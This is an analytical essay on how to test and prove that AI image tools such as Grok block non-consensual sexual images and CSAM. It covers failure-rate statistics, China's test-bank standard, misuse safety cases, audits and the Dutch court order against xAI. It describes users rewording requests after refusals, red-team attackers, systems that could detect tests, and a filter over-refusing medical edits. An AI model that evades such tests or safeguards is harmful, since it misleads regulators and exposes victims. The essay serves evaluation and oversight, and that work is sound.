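A model that produces no prohibited pictures in 3,000 test attempts could still have a failure rate of 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 prohibited pictures if users make a million attempts. At that rate, a user who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

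A few failures quickly raise the upper bound on the true failure rate. With three failures in 3,000 attempts, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the upper bound is about 0.26%. The testers would need three or fewer failures in about 7,800 attempts to be confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

These figures assume that attempts are independent, but in real tests they often aren't. If testers use 100 photographs and try 30 wordings on each, the results for one photograph tend to agree. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per photograph and ρ measures the agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. If ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 attempts are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, and a test with no failures supports an upper bound of 0.39% instead of 0.1%.

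An average rate of harmful outputs also doesn't show whether those outputs were occasional flukes or came from a method that elicits them every time. Testers can check by repeating each successful attempt, say 100 times. If a method keeps working, the provider needs to block it, however low the average is.

### Testing what people really ask for

Even a large test is misleading if its requests don't resemble real misuse. For example, a filter might stop every request for full nudity but only half the requests to put someone in a transparent bikini. A test with 2,700 nudity requests and 300 bikini requests would record 150 failures, or 5%. But if 80% of real abusive requests are for bikinis, the filter would miss 40% of abusive requests. Grok's safeguards seem to have worked roughly this way in January, since Grok typically refused nudity but allowed revealing clothes.

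A provider can learn what mix of requests users actually make from its own records, complaints from victims and public posts. The test also has to cover every way users can reach the model. When Offlimits presented pictures it had made with Grok, the companies repeated its requests and reported that the chatbot inside X refused them, but this didn't show whether the standalone app would refuse them. The test also has to account for location, because a provider may apply a filter only in some countries.

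Single requests are a particularly poor test of text outputs. A companion chatbot might answer a direct question about suicide well but agree with a user, after three months of nightly conversation, that nobody would miss them. To detect this, testers would have to simulate three months of conversation or examine real conversations with the users' permission.

### Estimating harm from public outputs

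Outsiders usually can't see a provider's records, but they can count what it publishes. In January, the campaign group CCDH used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that @Grok had posted, then scaled up the results. Each sampled image represented about 231 posted images, so the 101 sexualised images of children in the sample gave an estimate of 23,338, according to The Decoder.

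The estimate of 3 million sexualised images has a 95% sampling margin of error of only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for images of children is proportionally less precise because it rests on 101 cases, and the corresponding range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Even with an accurate tool, classification errors can shift the estimate several times further than sampling error does. Their effect depends on the share of flagged images that really belong in the category and the share of images in the category that the tool flags. If those shares were 91% and 99%, for example, the true total would be about 2.8 million. If they were reversed, it would be about 3.3 million. Classification errors can distort estimates for rare categories even more. If a tool wrongly flagged one in 400 of the other images as sexualised pictures of children, it would add about 50 false cases to a sample this size,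 so people need to check such images individually.

Other researchers reached compatible results with different methods. Conger and colleagues used one model to find women in 525,000 images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts were sexualised images of women. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two suggests that about 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing. The periods and definitions differ, but all three studies are unlikely to be badly wrong in the same direction.

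None of them measured a failure rate, because refused requests leave no picture to count. Grok could have produced three million sexualised images by fulfilling about 90% of 3.3 million requests or 10% of 30 million. CCDH also didn't examine the requests. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH's estimate therefore doesn't separate edits of real people's photographs from pictures that Grok generated from text.

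Public sampling is better evidence of whether a provider corrects harmful outputs. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, and some images that X had removed from posts still opened at their direct URLs. An outsider can repeat that check every week without the company's help.

### China's pass marks

China has gone furthest in setting numerical criteria for adequate control. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the registration process for public AI services. It lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and using someone's likeness without permission, and describes three banks of test questions.

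| Test bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated content, covering all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of outputs free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The third bank is a strength because it prevents a provider from passing by refusing everything. The standard also calls for monthly updates to the banks and a new assessment after important changes to the model. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before the service's other filters act, so it is stricter than it looks but doesn't measure what reaches users.

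A combined score has a serious weakness, because a model can score well overall while failing every question about a particular harm. Violence, obscenity and pornography together form one of the 31 risks, and only 50 of the 2,000 questions need to cover it. A model could fail all 50 and still score 97.5%. The refusal test has the same problem, because failing all 20 questions on one risk lowers the score by only 4 points out of 100. The samples are also small, so a model that refuses 95% of 300 questions might have a true refusal rate anywhere from about 92% to 97%.

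Fixed banks also encourage providers to train for the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is sensible, but a good score on questions used to improve the model is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. Attackers also go beyond the bank and change their requests after each refusal, whereas a test that uses each question once measures only how the model handles a first attempt. A better scheme would let providers use one set for training while an independent body kept another set secret and replaced it often.

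### Safety cases

A government can also require each provider to make a safety case for its own system, which is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The definition comes from Britain's Ministry of Defence, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, applies it to AI misuse. The paper distinguishes two kinds of safety case. In the first, the provider argues that the model can't do the harmful thing, and in the second, that safeguards prevent people from using an ability the model has. Any good image editor needs the second kind, because a model that edits images well is also able to make harmful ones.

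Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk above a stated threshold. Smaller claims support it, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Experts write harmful requests that represent how a novice would use the assistant.
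2. Paid attackers try to get those requests fulfilled, and the developer records how long each success takes.
3. A separate team measures how much time account bans would add.
4. A model converts the extra time into a change in risk.
5. The developer keeps testing after release, and corrects the system within a month if the risk is heading for the threshold.

The fourth step treats safeguards as a delay. If r requests would take time r/Q without safeguards, and getting round the safeguards takes a further E(r), then a person's chance of success after r/Q + E(r) is the same as it would have been after r/Q without them. Suppose a project needs 30 days with an unprotected assistant and the safeguards add 90. After 120 days, a novice will have got only as far as they would have in 30 days without safeguards, and many will have given up.

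Clymer and colleagues say the testers who attack a system should be more capable than its expected misusers, have at least equal resources, earn large rewards for success and own no shares in the developer. The developer shouldn't train the system on the testers' requests, except through the same routine fixes it would make when the system is in public use. These conditions suit tests of an image editor well.

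The time-based argument suits an image editor badly. The hypothetical novice has to work for at least two weeks, while a fake nude takes one successful request and perhaps a minute. In one simulation, a newly discovered way round all the safeguards took three months to push the risk over the threshold. But if users make 30,000 abusive requests a day to an image editor, and a tenth of them use a new method that always works, they get 90,000 pictures if the fix takes a month and 3,000 if it takes a day. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case like theirs is hard to justify when a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving harms as an open problem. They also call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. An image editor's safety case should therefore rest on the failure rate and the speed of correction, which people can measure more directly.

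### Audits, logs and access

Someone other than the provider has to check the argument, and legislators increasingly want this. In June 2026, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed independent audits of certain AI systems in the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), along with parental settings and child safety by design. But if the company chooses the test requests and supplies the test account, the auditor may examine a version of the system that no user ever meets. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested. Auditors should therefore run some of their tests through ordinary accounts that the provider can't identify.

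The provider's logs could supply evidence that no outside test can. xAI's lawsuit against Terry Harwood, a user in South Carolina, suggests what its logs contain. PCWPlus' *Beperelte egyik felhasználóját az xAI a Grokkal készített deepfake-ek miatt* reports xAI's allegations that he used two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026, that Grok refused him several times, and that he then reworded his requests. If xAI can reconstruct one user's attempts, refusals and successes, it could presumably do the same for a random sample of users and estimate a failure rate. That would be somewhat harder, because the police had already made an arrest in Harwood's case, while someone would first have to recognise the abuse in a random sample.

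A useful incident log would record when each failure began, how the company learned of it, when it stopped, and whether it came back in a later version. Average repair time can be misleading, since one weakness that stays open for six weeks may do more damage than 50 that the company closes within an hour each.

Independent researchers can also check providers' control, but they depend on access from companies that may not welcome them. AlgorithmWatch says X blocked its research into non-consensual sexual images. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over how it collected data from X for a study of hate speech. Conger and colleagues note that a court dismissed the suit and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to support such work with rewards for finding flaws in AI systems and a channel for reporting them. Regulators can compel access where researchers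 can't, but they need staff who know what to ask for.

### Testing for child abuse material lawfully

The most serious outputs are the hardest to test for. A tester who gets a model to produce CSAM may be committing a crime. British developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing such images even when testing a model's safety, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). The UK government concluded in a policy paper that developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked.

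Britain's answer is to authorise particular testers. Under the plan, approved technology companies and child safety charities could examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Hanson's (2025) *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* says the power also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The power works through regulations, so passing the Act doesn't by itself protect anyone who starts testing. The Act also creates an offence covering AI models optimised to make CSAM, which the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says were previously legal. To test how easily strangers could retrain its open-weight model to make CSAM, a developer might have to build such a model itself, and would need authorisation for that too. In July, the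 official text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) still marked the offence as not yet in force.

The European Parliament and Council state in the ban's preamble that the "without right" defence can cover such tests when their purpose is to check compliance. But the defence has to exist in national law, so a provider may be treated differently in Ireland and Poland. INHOPE notes that a revised EU directive on child sexual abuse, which covers AI systems designed or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material, still needed formal adoption in early December.

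American testers have the least protection. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own possession law, but a state can't exempt anyone from the stricter federal laws. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn says testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" and calls for a narrow federal safe harbour. A bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim would protect companies that follow new guidelines in good faith, but the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI* describes it as covering training data, which is a different stage from testing.

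Providers can test parts of a system without making illegal pictures. They can disconnect the image generator, send written requests to the request filter, and measure how many it stops. They can also check whether the model refuses to undress adults, and separately whether it estimates ages accurately from ordinary photographs. But a model might pass both of these checks and still fail when a request combines undressing and age, so an authorised tester's results on the whole system are stronger evidence than any number of partial tests.

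### Who has to prove it

The Amsterdam court had to decide a case in which neither side had good numbers. Offlimits asked it to stop Grok from undressing people without their consent and from producing CSAM. The companies said they shared both aims and had already taken effective measures. On 9 March 2026, three days before the hearing, Offlimits told the companies' lawyers that its tests could still produce such material. The lawyers reasonably asked for the accounts, exact requests, dates and results so that the companies could investigate. The same day, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, without any check by Grok that he had agreed.

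On 26 March the court ruled for Offlimits because the companies hadn't sufficiently shown that their measures worked, while Offlimits had raised reasonable doubt. Several things counted against the companies. They claimed that Grok couldn't produce such material, yet also argued that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. Their measures of 4 and 20 January apparently didn't apply to the standalone app. They said they hadn't tested requests mentioning underage people because that was prohibited, which the judge thought inconsistent with their certainty that such requests always failed. The court didn't decide whether Offlimits' pictures of a fictional girl, whose age Offlimits put at about 14, were illegal.

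The companies also argued that the user makes the picture and merely "uses Grok as a tool". The judge didn't need to settle who was liable, because xAI controls what Grok can do and so was the right party to prevent unlawful pictures, whether or not users were also responsible.

| Company | What the order forbids |
| --- | --- |
| xAI | Using Grok to make or distribute sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent; producing or distributing CSAM in the Netherlands |
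| X Corp. | Offering Grok on X while xAI breaches the first ban |
| X Internet Unlimited Company | Offering Grok on X while xAI breaches either ban |

Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, and has to confirm in writing how it has complied. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026) reports the same daily amount. A company would reach its limit after 100 days, and the three together could owe at most €30 million under this order.

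The court limited the order's first ban to people who live in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI can no longer offer the function anywhere, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives. Offlimits is probably right about the practical effect, unless xAI finds a way to identify Dutch residents.

Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* reads the ruling as depending on whether the companies had made such images impossible or reasonable doubt remained. That standard would be far too strict as a general rule, since some doubt always remains about a system that millions of people use. It makes more sense as a response to these companies' claim that producing such images was impossible, which one video is enough to refute. If xAI had said that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, and had supported this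 with a proper test, the judge would have needed to know how many times Offlimits had tried.

The order is nevertheless close to a duty of result, because it forbids the pictures and makes no exception for a provider that took adequate measures. The judge reasoned that the companies would pay nothing if the pictures were as impossible to make as they said. A provider that exaggerates its safeguards in court can therefore be held to what it claimed. The European Audiovisual Observatory's summary goes a little further and describes X as barred from offering Grok for as long as people can still exploit it to make illicit content.

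It seems right to ask the provider for more evidence than the complainant, because the provider has the logs, can run thousands of tests overnight and decides how the system works. Offlimits could only try things and take screenshots. But a provider can't answer a complaint about a failure it can't reproduce, and a rival could fabricate screenshots. A fair division would require the complainant to produce either a failure that others can repeat or a sound sample of public outputs. The provider would then have to show how often its system fails. The EU ban's reference to measures that "demonstrably" work supports this division, although an authority seeking a fine still has to establish the breach. In a criminal case, the prosecutor should carry the whole burden of proof, because an executive's liberty may be at stake.

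### A worked evidence file

Suppose a company runs an AI photo editor that receives a million requests a day, about 30,000 of them abusive. The company claims that fewer than one in 1,000 abusive attempts succeeds. It hires an outside auditor, who uses complaints and logs to write realistic requests of four kinds: full nudity, transparent clothing, sexual poses and short videos. The auditor makes 3,000 attempts of each kind, using photographs of consenting adults, unidentified accounts and several languages.

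Five of the 12,000 attempts succeed, all involving transparent clothing. The overall rate is 0.04%, with an upper bound of about 0.09%, which appears to support the claim, but the rate for transparent clothing is 0.17%, with an upper bound of about 0.35%. The company retrains its filter, and the auditor makes 3,000 more attempts of that kind with new photographs. None succeeds, which lowers the upper bound for transparent clothing to 0.1%, the same as for the other three kinds of attempt.

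The rest of the file might look like this:

| Question | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the test match real use? | Random sample of 100,000 delivered pictures, screened by software and then by people | 3 prohibited pictures |
| How many lawful requests does it refuse? | 2,000 lawful edits, including 100 medical ones | 40 refused, 30 of them medical |
| How fast does the company respond? | 10 unannounced drills, each using a new method | 9 closed within a day, 1 after nine days |
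| Do the results last? | Fresh tests and all earlier successful attacks, repeated before each update | One update postponed after an old weakness returned |
| What about children? | Results from a legally authorised tester | Not yet available |

The sample of delivered pictures is an important check on the other evidence. A failure rate of 0.1% would produce at most 30 prohibited pictures a day among roughly 950,000 delivered, or about three in 100,000, which is what the reviewers found. If they had found 40 in 100,000, the editor would be producing about 380 a day. The real failure rate would then be nearer 1.3%, and users would evidently have discovered something that the auditor's requests missed.

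The average refusal rate of 2% looks acceptable, but the editor refused 30 of the 100 medical requests, so the company needs a separate route for patients who consent. The drill may have been slow because the method worked only in Portuguese and nobody on the response team read the language. Hiring someone who does would probably prevent more harm than another small improvement to the English filter.

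Such a file needn't be expensive. If each attempt costs five cents to generate and ten cents to review, the 15,000 attempts cost $2,250, though skilled attackers and the auditor's time would cost much more. A regulator could reasonably accept the file for pictures of adults, on condition that the company fixes the Portuguese gap and reports again after the next major update. It should withhold judgement on pictures of children until an authorised tester has examined the editor, and in the meantime could ask the company to block edits to photographs of anyone who might be a minor.
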